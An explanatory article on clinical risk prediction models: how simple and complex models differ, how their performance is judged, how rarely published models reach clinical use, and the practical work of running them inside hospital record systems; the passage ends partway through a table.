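# Why complex machine-learning risk models stall before clinical use, and whether interpretable models do better

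## What is a clinical prediction model, and what makes one complex or interpretable?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age or a blood test result, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition (a diagnostic model) or will develop it (a prognostic model). These facts are called predictors. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an older and a newer example. The older one is a regression equation for the risk of a permanent stoma after surgery for an obstructing bowel cancer. The newer one is a deep-learning model that uses a heart tracing with a normal rhythm to estimate the probability that the patient has atrial fibrillation.

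Researchers build many more clinical prediction models than hospitals and practices use. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, list several explanations from earlier work: badly chosen prediction tasks, the difficulty of installing a large and complex model, and the lack of a trusted route from the research dataset to the clinic. The obvious remedy for complexity is to use models simple enough for a person to read. Whether that would help depends on what "complex" means and on how one judges whether a model is useful.

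### One patient, five calculations

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is on a medical ward, two days into treatment for pneumonia. She is awake and lucid. She breathes 22 times a minute, her oxygen saturation is 94% on room air, her systolic blood pressure is 108, her pulse 104 and her temperature 38.4 °C. Her nurse has to decide whether to continue her current care or call someone who can judge whether she needs intensive care. Models studied for this decision usually predict clinical deterioration, meaning death on the ward or transfer to an intensive care unit within 24 hours.

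In a British hospital, the nurse would probably use NEWS2, the 2017 version of the Royal College of Physicians' National Early Warning Score. It assigns points to six measurements that nurses already take, and adds 2 points if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. On the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), this woman's breathing rate earns 2 points, and her saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature earn 1 each, for a total of 6. Under the companion chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent response, and 7 or more brings a team that includes staff with critical care skills. If she needed oxygen to hold her saturation at 94%, her total would be 8, enough to bring that team. NEWS2 is a risk score, a model that adds small whole-number points. Many risk scores include a table that converts the total into a probability, but NEWS2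 links the total directly to a clinical response.

A logistic regression multiplies each predictor by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results to a constant. It then converts the sum, s, into a probability between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With coefficients invented for illustration, s might be −9 + 0.15 × breathing rate + 0.02 × pulse. For this woman, s is −3.62 and her risk is about 2.6%. If her breathing rate rose to 30, s would be −2.42 and her risk about 8%. A single coefficient can only make risk rise or fall steadily as a predictor increases. Unless the builder adds a further term by hand, the regression therefore can't assign high risk to both very fast and very slow breathing, as NEWS2 does by giving 3 points for 25 or more breaths a minute and 3 points for 8 or fewer.

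A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the breathing rate is above 20 and, if so, whether the systolic pressure is below 110. The answers lead to an end point, or leaf, and the patient's risk is the share of past patients in that leaf who had the outcome. In *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS)*, Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues estimated the risk of death this way, using vital signs from 35,585 admissions to one hospital. They grew a separate tree for each vital sign and converted the leaves into points, so their final model is a score.

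Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. A sum of hundreds of trees is hard to read, even though each small tree is easy to read alone. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) used gradient boosting to build an early warning model with 97 predictors, including laboratory results, nurses' assessments and recent trends in vital signs. The program recalculates the risk whenever a new observation enters the patient's record and rescales it to a number from 0 to 100.

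A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function after each layer, so that later layers work on combinations formed in earlier ones. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent network with 55 predictors for the ward task. It carries forward a summary of the patient's earlier observations and combines that with each new set. One version also uses medical terms from the clinical notes, drawn from a vocabulary of 31,418 concepts. The final step uses the same curve as logistic regression, but where the regression applies it to a sum that the nurse could write out on paper, the network applies it to the result of a great many fitted weights, few of which correspond to anything with a clinical name.

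### Two meanings of complexity

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) places clinical prediction models on a scale of "complexity and opacity", from transparent points scores through logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. The scale is a reasonable guide to how hard a model's calculations are to follow, but it leaves out how many predictors the model needs, which causes separate problems.

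The number of predictors largely determines the work of installation. Someone has to find each one in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or practice stores and displays patient data, then settle its units and decide how the program should handle missing values. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues carried most old values forward indefinitely but treated a lactate result as missing after 24 hours, because doctors tend to order that test only for patients who are already getting worse. Of the three health systems in which they tested the model, one had more gaps in its white-cell counts, another in its records of mental status, and the third in its nurses' ratings of bedsore risk. Because each predictor can bring problems of this kind, a boosted model with eight predictors may well be easier to install than a logistic regression with 500, however many trees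 the boosted model contains.

A model is interpretable if a person can read and check its whole calculation, as with a points score, a short regression equation or a small tree. It is complex if a person cannot follow the calculation, as with a boosted ensemble or a neural network. A model with few predictors can still be complex, because complexity in this sense depends on the form of the calculation. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on heart patients in intensive care, describes a neural network by Thiele and colleagues that used only systolic blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and heart rate.

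Complexity and interpretability are separate but related properties. Each term in a 500-term regression is easy to understand, but nobody is going to check all 500, so a regression equation must be short to be interpretable in practice. There is no agreed number of terms at which a regression stops being readable. Hu (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, observes that the field has no consensus on how to measure or compare interpretability at all. Hu also distinguishes two kinds of logistic regression. In the statistical kind, researchers choose the candidate predictors beforehand on clinical or theoretical grounds. In the machine-learning kind, an algorithm may pick them from a broader set and tune the settings for predictive performance. Both produce mathematically similar equations that a reader can check if they are short,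 so a machine-learning model is not necessarily unreadable.

Checking a model can catch errors that come from quirks in its data. Badriyah and colleagues' decision tree for temperature had a leaf below 32.1 °C in which no patient had died. Under their rule for assigning points, that leaf should have earned 0, the same as a healthy temperature. They could see the leaf and knew that a patient that cold is in danger, so they gave it 3. The same quirk would be much harder to spot in a boosted ensemble.

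Developers of complex models often supply a post hoc explanation, a separate calculation that estimates which predictors drove the output. The best-known method is SHAP. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15%, against an average of 10%. SHAP divides the 5-point difference into +2 percentage points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications.

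Any type of model can be closed to inspection if it is proprietary, meaning that its owner does not publish the full calculation. A doctor cannot check a secret regression any more than a neural network.

### Ranking, calibration and net benefit

Suppose a model runs on 1,000 ward patients, of whom 100 deteriorate. It flags 300 patients, and 80 of the 100 are among them.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
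|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The most common measure of such a model's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher estimated risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Statisticians call this ability to rank patients "discrimination". The patients in this example form 90,000 pairs of one who deteriorated and one who did not. If the AUROC were 0.80, the patient who deteriorated would have the higher estimated risk in 72,000 of those pairs. The AUROC can't be calculated from the table, because the table covers a single cut-off and the AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

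Kotula and colleagues treated the AUROC as secondary to the area under the precision-recall curve in their study, because they thought the AUROC could look flattering for a rare outcome even when most alarms are false. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC is not misleading, since it measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and that the burden of false alarms needs a separate measure. The area under the precision-recall curve takes no direct account of patients the model correctly does not flag, and it changes with how common the outcome is. Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger argument, but only if researchers also report the separate measure, because a ward manager cannot tell from the AUROC alone that 220 of 300 alarms will be false.

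Net benefit is the measure that counts them. It begins with an action threshold, the risk at which clinicians would act. Say that the doctors on this ward would send a critical care nurse to any patient with a risk of 10% or more. For a patient at exactly 10%, nine such visits in ten turn out to be unnecessary, and doctors who think the visit only just worthwhile are in effect accepting nine unnecessary visits for one useful one. Each false positive therefore counts against the model as 1/9 of a true positive. For a threshold t the weight is t/(1 − t). The net benefit of the model is

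80/1000 − (220/1000 × 1/9) = 0.080 − 0.024 = 0.056 per patient.

Sending the nurse to all 1,000 patients gives a net benefit of 100/1000 − (900/1000 × 1/9), which is 0, and sending her to nobody also gives 0. The model has the same net benefit as a method that finds 56 of the 100 deteriorating patients with no false alarms. If visits were so scarce that an unnecessary one did 3/7 as much harm as a useful one does good, a threshold of 30%, the same 300 flags would have a net benefit of −0.014, and the ward would do better without them. The threshold is a medical judgement. Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians in several countries what threshold they would use for a model of ovarian cancer, and the answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

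Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. The ovarian cancer model, ADNEX, estimates before surgery whether a tumour is malignant. In 894 women from a later period than the data it was built on, it ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91. But 434 of the women had cancer, 23% more than the model predicted, and its estimates were too low across almost the whole range of risk.

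Despite the error, ADNEX still had some use for choosing the type of surgery. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, for a net benefit of 0.44. This was only slightly better than treating every woman as high risk, which would have given a net benefit of 0.43 because nearly half of the women had cancer.

Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Dividing the ward model's risks by 100 would also preserve their ranking, but no patient's risk would exceed 1%, so nobody would reach the 10% threshold and the net benefit would fall from 0.056 to 0. Ordinary technical choices can cause errors of this kind. Churpek and colleagues fitted eCARTv5 to data from which they had removed enough uneventful cases that half of the remainder ended in deterioration, a common technique when outcomes are rare. The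 raw output of a model fitted that way would greatly overstate risk on a real ward, and they transformed it before use. The 0-to-100 score that clinicians see is not a percentage either. In past records from 21 hospitals, deterioration followed within 24 hours after 14.2% of scores of 97 or more.

### From development to maintenance

Good results from the hospital where a model was built belong to development, the first stage. Development includes internal validation, in which researchers test the model on patients from the same population, for instance some held back from training. In external validation, they test the finished model on patients from another place or a later time. Churpek and colleagues built eCARTv5 on admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois and validated it on admissions in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Of the Illinois patients, 27% had sepsis and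 32% were Black, compared with 36% and 14% in the first validation group. This is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to.

Next, engineers connect the model to the EHR, and a cautious hospital runs it for a time without showing clinicians the output. Live data differ from archived data. When Churpek and colleagues compared eCARTv5 scores calculated in real time with scores calculated afterwards for the same hospital stays, the live system had produced 12% more scores, with an average of 53 instead of 49. They suspect the differences came from corrected readings and from vital signs that staff had entered late and backdated.

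An impact study tests whether using the model changes decisions, outcomes or costs. Saelmans and colleagues place it before full implementation, but the two steps overlap in practice because the study needs at least a trial installation. Even accurate models need an impact study. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that models can harm patients even when they keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment, the routine use of a model's output in care. The harm comes from a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a model gives a group of patients a poor chance of survival, and their doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped, the resulting deaths make the prediction look correct.

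A model then needs maintenance for as long as it is in use, because patients, tests and treatments change. The simplest update is recalibration. Van Calster and colleagues fitted a small regression that converted the old ADNEX estimates into new ones, which brought predicted and observed risks closer together without changing how patients ranked by risk. Saelmans and colleagues describe larger changes: dropping predictors, adding new ones, merging several models into one, or updating the model on a schedule. Adding a predictor means going back to the EHR to find it, settling its units and deciding what to do when it is missing.

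## How many published models ever reach patients?

Few published models reach the stage of needing an update. No complete register of clinical prediction models exists, so researchers have estimated how many reach patients by sampling papers, questioning the people who wrote them and asking hospitals which models they use. Because these methods count different things, a careless reader could conclude that almost no models reach patients or that 71% do.

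### A quarter of a million papers

Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that about 248,000 articles developing a clinical prediction model had been published by 2024. Their search of two medical databases for 1995 to 2020 returned 5.7 million records, too many to read, so they drew 410 at random from each year, 10,660 in all. Of these, 222 were development articles; 109 used regression and 113 used other methods. They multiplied each year's share of development articles by that year's total records, with a small correction for articles the search would miss. This gave an estimate of 147,714 articles for 1995 to 2020, with a 95% confidence interval from about 125,000 to 170,000.

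The remaining 100,000 or so come from extending the trend back to 1950 and forward to 2024, so they depend on an assumption about growth. The total may well be too low, because the search covered only articles in English and used search terms that predate the popularity of machine learning. But it counts articles rather than new models, and some articles contain several new models while others update old ones. Some of the 113 articles without regression described scoring rules that are easy to interpret, built from each predictor's separate association with the outcome, rather than complex models.

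Counts of published models leave out those that researchers abandon before publication. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, examined 928 observational studies on ClinicalTrials.gov (the US study registry) in which investigators planned to build or test a prediction model. They estimated that 12% of such studies lead to a matching paper within five years of starting and 28% within ten. They probably missed some papers because they relied largely on authors citing the registration number, but much modelling work evidently never gets published.

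Even a published model may be unusable from the paper alone. Only 37 of the 109 regression articles (34%) printed the final model's full formula, including the constant. Without the constant, a reader can use the coefficients to rank patients but cannot calculate anyone's risk. Most regression equations fit in a small table, so complexity does not explain the omissions.

### What became of 109 regression models

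In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) screened the 5,821 publications that had cited the same 109 articles by February 2022, looking for later external validations and impact studies. Because the newer articles had had less time to attract either, they used a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each article only for as long as they could follow it.

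The estimated probability of external validation was 13% within five years and 16% within ten (95% interval 8% to 23%), so most models validated within ten years were validated in the first five. The estimated probability of an impact study within ten years was 1% (0% to 4%), which reflects a single article whose model had two impact studies. Of the 18 articles with a later validation, half had one or two validations and one had 25.

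These figures somewhat understate how often models are validated. Fourteen articles already included an external validation, and 25 of the 109 (23%) had one either at publication or later. Citation searches also find only 20% to 54% of relevant papers, according to earlier estimates quoted by Arshi and colleagues, who searched two databases and checked references by hand to improve on that. An earlier follow-up of selected models from before 2010 found a higher ten-year validation rate of 38%, which still leaves most models untested by anyone after publication.

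Many of the 109 may not have been worth validating. Half were built on about 300 patients or fewer, and 58% on patients from one centre. At any given time, articles that presented their model in a usable form, whether a formula, a chart or a points score, were about four times as likely as the others to get their first later validation (hazard ratio 4.25, interval 1.60 to 11.2). Neither the number of patients nor reporting how well the model performed predicted which ones other researchers validated.

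Publishing a model in usable form is probably close to a precondition for outside testing, since nobody can test a model they cannot run. The fourfold figure is much less certain and could be far off. The analysis was unplanned, it rests on 18 validated articles, and authors who print their model may also be more likely to promote it and ask colleagues to test it.

Arshi and colleagues also asked each article's authors whether clinicians had used the model in practice. They received replies about 34 of the 109 articles, and the authors reported use for 17 of them. Half is probably too high an estimate for published models overall, because people whose model is in use have more reason to reply, and some may overstate how far it has spread. If none of the other 75 models had been used, the share would be 17 in 109, or 16%.

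The articles with and without a reply were similar in methodological quality, in how well their models ranked patients and in how often the models had been validated. This similarity offers little reassurance about the missing replies, because there is little sign that used models differ from unused ones in those respects. Only 4 of the 17 used models had an external validation after publication and none had an impact study, so clinicians had evidently adopted most of them without waiting for the later stages of testing. Where articles reported how well the model ranked patients, the median was 0.75 for the used models and 0.80 for the whole sample, on a scale equivalent to the AUROC.

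Even 16% of the 82,772 regression articles that Arshi's team estimated for 1995 to 2020 would be about 13,000 articles with a model that somebody has used on patients. That use can be slight. The median number of sites was five, but the lower quartile was one, and the authors could count past use as well as present use.

### Models that hospitals have installed

Saelmans and colleagues instead searched for papers that described a model in clinical use. They found far fewer models, 56 in 37 papers published between 2010 and the start of 2024. Random forests made up 29% of them, logistic regressions 27% and gradient boosting 21%. (A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the patients.) The table below groups the models they list by type, where they were installed and whether anyone updated them.

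| Type of model | Total | Hospital software | Web application | Patient decision aid | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Other simple risk model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Random forest, boosting, neural network or other complex model | 39 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 56 | 35 | 18 | 3 | 7 |

Complex models make up 70% of the list. Two-thirds of them ran inside hospital software, compared with 9 of the 15 logistic regressions (60%), so there is little sign that being hard to interpret keeps a model out of hospital systems. Having many predictors did not always prevent installation either, since one random forest used 9,614. Saelmans and colleagues nonetheless considered most of the 56 models parsimonious, meaning that they used few predictors, and suggested that this helps with installation. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of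 models that were never implemented.

"In clinical use" is a generous label for some of these models, because the existence of a web application where doctors can enter a patient's values does not show that any doctor uses it. Only 4 of the 18 had any assessment of their impact. External validation was as rare as in the author survey, at 27% of the 56 models. Only seven of the 56 (13%) had been updated. Five of those seven were logistic regressions, but they came from only two papers, which is too little evidence to show that simple models are better maintained.

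The list is also an unusual sample. Two hospital groups, in Taiwan and Austria, supplied about a quarter of the models, and nearly all of theirs were complex. Both groups had set up teams of clinicians, data scientists and hospital software experts early on, so their success may owe more to the teams than to the type of model. The review left out diagnostic models and models that predict when an outcome will occur. It also missed work whose authors did not describe it as implementation, and failed installations that nobody wrote up. NEWS2 is not on the list, although White and colleagues name its predecessor as one of the few widely validated models that guidelines recommend.

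In the October 2026 editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present the 248,000 articles alongside the 56 installed models, but note that the reviews behind these figures differ in scope and method. The ratio of about one installed model per 4,400 articles greatly understates how often models are used, because most clinical use of prediction models is never reported in a paper about installation. The author survey found 17 used models in a random sample of just 109 articles.

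### Counts within one field

Reviews of a single disease avoid some of these mismatches, because they look for evidence of use in the same papers that present the models. The most recent, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026), covers 169 machine-learning studies of chronic kidney disease published since 2021. There was no evidence of deployment in 159 of them. Nine described a prototype, one described operational use assessed retrospectively, and none was a prospective impact study.

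Much of this work was never likely to reach a clinic. In 122 of the studies, the model detected kidney disease that was already present, often from the same blood tests that doctors use to diagnose it. Sixty studies used one public dataset of 400 cases, on which researchers have tried many algorithms, sometimes reporting accuracy close to 100%. Such models stall because doctors have no use for them, and rewriting them as points scores would not help. However, two-thirds of the papers had appeared since 2024, and Suleiman and colleagues recorded only what each paper reported, so they would have counted a model that a hospital installed a year after publication as undeployed.

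Models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seem to have done better. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* reviewed 52 studies and found roughly five that described live clinical use, including Duke University's Sepsis Watch. By contrast, *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* reviewed 226 studies of software that extracts information from doctors' notes, and all but two of the systems were proofs of concept. Of those two, one was a pilot and the other had only just entered clinical use. Many of the 226 studies did not involve risk models, so the low rate reflects clinical software research in general more than prediction.

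### What hospitals say they use

In a federally funded survey of US acute care hospitals, however, 71% reported using predictive AI connected to their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of the hospitals that used it, 80% had models from their EHR vendor, 52% had models from another company and 50% had built some of their own. Use was 90% among hospitals with the market-leading EHR vendor and 50% among the rest.

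The survey's 71% is a share of hospitals, not models, so nearly all published models could still be unused. If a vendor turns on one sepsis model for a thousand hospitals, the survey would count them all as users, even though they share a single model that may never have appeared in a journal.

"Predictive AI" is also a broad category here. The survey asked about "machine learning or other predictive models" and gave APACHE IV, a statistical model for intensive care patients, as an example of the second kind. Chang and colleagues do not report the two kinds separately, so we can't tell from their figures how many hospitals run a complex model. The category also includes tools for billing and for predicting missed appointments, but about 92% of users had a clinical use for their models, which was to predict the course or risks of inpatients.

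Huang, Lyu and colleagues analysed the same survey independently in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and put adoption at about 75% over 2023 and 2024. They call this machine learning, but their measure also counts hospitals that use any other predictive model. They found that hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent, the kinds that use these tools least. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Both teams gave extra weight to respondents that resembled the missing hospitals, which corrects for known differences such as size but not for unmeasured ones such as interest in the technology.

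In Huang and colleagues' data, adoption was 92% among hospitals with leading vendors and 57% among the others. Adjusting for size, ownership, location and membership of a hospital group reduced the gap from 35 percentage points to about 21. The vendor therefore seems to affect adoption independently of these factors, because of access to the record system. In 2024, 17% of hospitals using predictive models did not know who had developed them.

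Newer figures cover AI applications of any kind, including those that predict nothing about a patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports on a market-research survey of executives at 120 health systems, 75% of which used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its questions about AI in this year's hospital survey, but the latest published answers are from 2024.

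### Do simple models get further?

No cohort study has yet followed both simple and complex models from publication to use. Arshi and colleagues came close. Their screening found 113 model-development articles that didn't use regression and 109 that did, but they followed only the 109 that used regression.

The available indirect comparisons conflict. Articles without regression made up 44% of the estimated total for 1995 to 2020, whereas complex models made up 70% of the installed models in the Saelmans review. These figures suggest that complex models are more likely than simple ones to be installed, but the review may overrepresent complex models because 35 of its 37 papers date from 2018 or later, when machine learning was popular, and it missed scores that nurses and doctors add up by hand. Deng and colleagues cite a figure that points the other way. Of 10,462 machine-learning algorithms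 covered by 220 systematic reviews, fewer than 1% had a reported external validation. This is not directly comparable with the 16% for regression articles, because it counts algorithms rather than articles. A paper that tries ten algorithms on one dataset adds ten to the denominator, although its authors probably don't expect all ten to be validated.

Many regression models stall before clinical use, so being readable is not enough to get a model adopted. Hospitals also install complex models, especially those supplied by their EHR vendor or by a team that already works with their software. It is still unclear whether complexity lowers a model's chances of adoption when models have equal backing.

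## What does it take to run a model inside an electronic health record?

A hospital that wants to run a published model has to connect it to patient records itself, while one that gets a model from its EHR vendor avoids much of this work. The amount of work depends on how many predictors the model uses, where the hospital keeps them, and who will respond to the result.

### The path of one prediction

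Suppose the hospital treating the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia wants software to recalculate her risk of deterioration throughout the day. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system Stanford built to run researchers' models on live patient data. Any such system needs roughly the same steps.

First, something has to start the calculation. At Stanford this is either an event, such as a doctor signing an order for a blood test, or a timer that goes off at a set interval, such as every 15 minutes. The EHR sends the program the patient's identifier after an event, but when a timer goes off, the program has to retrieve a list of patients on the ward from the EHR. This step also determines which patients get a prediction. If researchers built the model on adults outside intensive care, the program needs a rule to exclude everyone else, and that rule can use only the data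 in the EHR at that moment.

Next, the program fetches each predictor from the EHR's live database. Stanford's researchers build their models from a warehouse, a copy of this database made by technicians who converted the data several times and reorganised it for research. Someone therefore has to work out which live field corresponds to each predictor's warehouse column. There may be several candidates, because a hospital can store blood pressures from an arm cuff separately from those measured inside an artery, or change the code for a blood test when it replaces a laboratory machine.

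The units have to match too. The woman's temperature of 38.4 °C is 101.1 °F. If the live field held Fahrenheit and the program read it as Celsius, NEWS2 would give her 2 points for temperature instead of 1. That would raise her total from 6 to 7, enough to bring the critical care team. A nurse would recognize 101 °C as an error, but a program will accept it unless someone has written a check for impossible values.

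Some predictors will be missing. On her second day, the woman may have a white-cell count from that morning but no lactate result at all. For each predictor, the developers have to decide whether the program should reuse an old value, substitute a typical one, pass a blank to the model, or not calculate a score.

Running the calculation is often the easiest step. Stanford's system can run anything from a short regression to a neural network, although Corbin and colleagues warn that more complex models respond more slowly and may need a graphics processor.

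The result then has to reach someone who can act on it. The program can add it to a column of the ward's patient list, a row of the vital-signs chart or a message to a particular doctor without interrupting anyone, or it can interrupt the clinician with an alert. The program also logs the prediction, the time and the inputs. A second program later adds the patient's outcome to the log, so that the hospital can check whether the model still ranks patients well and remains calibrated.

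### Interfaces to the record system

An outside program can fetch data through Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard format for exchanging health records. Under FHIR, a pulse reading or laboratory result is a small package containing a code, a value, a unit and a time. A program written for one hospital should therefore be able to request the same package from another. The program can also send results back. *FHIR-Former* describes a model that stores each patient's risk as a standard FHIR record, which clinicians' software can display and which also serves as the log.

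The FHIR standard leaves many details to each hospital, so two hospitals can both comply with it and still use different codes for the same measurement. *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources for Inpatient Deterioration Detection With Time-Series Vital Signs* describes a system that needed vital signs from several separate hospital programs. FHIR's specification for vital signs was not yet mature, so the developers had to write their own detailed rules for recording them.

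CDS Hooks is a companion standard for clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians while they work. When a clinician does something in the EHR, such as prescribing a drug, the EHR calls an outside service. According to *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services*, the call includes the context and any patient data the service requested in advance, and the service must respond almost immediately. It returns a "card" that the EHR shows to the clinician. In *Shared Interoperable Clinical Decision Support Service for Drug-Allergy Interaction Checks*, for example, the card gives the result of checking a new prescription against the patient's recorded allergies.

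This arrangement works well for advice about an order that a doctor is placing. It works less well for monitoring a ward, because a patient can deteriorate while nobody has her record open, so nothing triggers the calculation. Running the model on a timer is better for monitoring.

A third option is to run the model on the EHR vendor's platform, such as Epic's Nebula. Corbin and colleagues note that this reduces maintenance and makes it easier to share a model among hospitals with the same vendor, but that models researchers have built from their own hospital's data warehouse remain hard to install. Stanford therefore runs its models on separate cloud computers and connects them to Epic through FHIR, Epic's own data connections and Epic's alerts. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports a live installation with a similar setup, for a model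 that predicts whether a genetic test will find a disease-causing variant.

Some hospitals run the model on a copy of the record that refreshes once a day instead of connecting it to the live record. This is enough for a list that doctors read each morning, but too slow to catch a patient whose breathing rate has doubled in the past few hours.

### Data that exist only in retrospect

Whichever interface a hospital chooses, it can deliver only what staff have already recorded. A research dataset is a finished record, so it also contains facts that nobody knew while the patient was still in the hospital. For example, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, coders usually assign diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has left, without noting when a doctor made the diagnosis. A model that uses these codes to predict death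 during the same admission relies on information recorded after the outcome, a fault called label leakage.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well diagnostic codes alone could predict death in hospital. The models were trained and tested on data from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, without vital signs, blood tests or medications. A logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.973 for a gradient-boosted model and 0.971 for a random forest. The regression also scored higher than published models that had used much more of the record. Its most heavily weighted codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

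Ramadan and colleagues then examined 92 papers that used MIMIC data to predict an event within the same admission. Of these, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission, although according to the database's documentation those codes are assigned after discharge. Leakage may not account for all of these models' performance, because some codes describe conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors knew about when the patient arrived. But a hospital could not run the models as published, since most of the codes would not exist when it needed the prediction.

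A simple model is just as vulnerable, as the regression's AUROC shows. Its coefficients made the error easy to see, because any doctor reading them would find brain death near the top. But palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders also ranked near the top of the influential codes in the two complex models, so the same doctor could have caught the problem there. Catching it depends on whether someone with clinical knowledge looks before publication.

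Some timing errors are harder to spot. A vital sign often has two times in the record, one for when the nurse took it and another for when she entered it. If she measures a pulse at 14:00 and enters it at 14:40, a live model can't use it at 14:15. A researcher who sorts the data by time of measurement will give the model the pulse 40 minutes before it would have been available. The team at PREDICT, a programme at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that builds and installs machine-learning models, therefore uses the time of entry (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*).

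In another PREDICT project, the team planned to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant. But they realised that every transplant patient had first joined a waiting list. Once a child is on the list, doctors already know that a transplant is planned, so the model would have been predicting a decision they had already made. The team changed the predicted outcome to death or joining the list.

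Predictors can also reflect what clinicians already suspect. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch, whose model uses antibiotic treatment and lactate tests among its inputs. The team had found that including such actions improved performance, and using them isn't leakage because the live system has these data. But doctors often order a lactate test because they are worried about sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore come from the doctors' own suspicions, and an alert that comes after they order the test may tell them little.

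### Running the model in silence

Hospitals can find many of these faults in a silent run, a trial period in which staff don't see the predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a typical one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and researchers compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

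Corbin and colleagues ran 12 random forests silently at Stanford for five weeks in early 2023. When a doctor signed an order for a blood test, each model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The eventual aim was to discourage tests with predictable results. All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live data than on archived data. The drop averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, where the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

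Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: patients or practice had changed, some data in the warehouse were not available live, and some of the mapping between warehouse and live data was imperfect. Their comparison can't separate these reasons because the archived data ended in 2021 and the live run came more than a year later. Whatever the cause, the lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to switch a model on.

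A silent run also measures accuracy more cleanly than visible use does. Once staff respond to predictions, a patient they save from deteriorating looks like a false alarm in the log. But because staff don't see the predictions during a silent run, it can't test whether they would respond to them.

Sepsis Watch first ran silently for three months, with its warnings hidden from the doctors treating patients, while Duke's team fixed differences in data formats, tested the whole system and chose the alert threshold. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases with a 72-hour delay. The team told them to contact the doctors in charge if they saw a patient who needed immediate help.

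Not every silent run is this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true. This is a serious gap because a model can score well against an outcome label that is itself wrong. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) attributes the variation to a lack of clear guidance on how to run these trials.

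### Seven predictors or a hundred

The more predictors a model uses, the more likely it is that at least one input is missing or incorrectly mapped. If each input is present and correctly mapped 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the probability that all n inputs are sound is 0.99^n. The table also shows the result if each input is sound 99.9% of the time.

| Number of predictors | All sound if each is sound 99% of the time | All sound if each is sound 99.9% of the time |
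|---|---|---|
| 7, as in NEWS2 | 93% | 99% |
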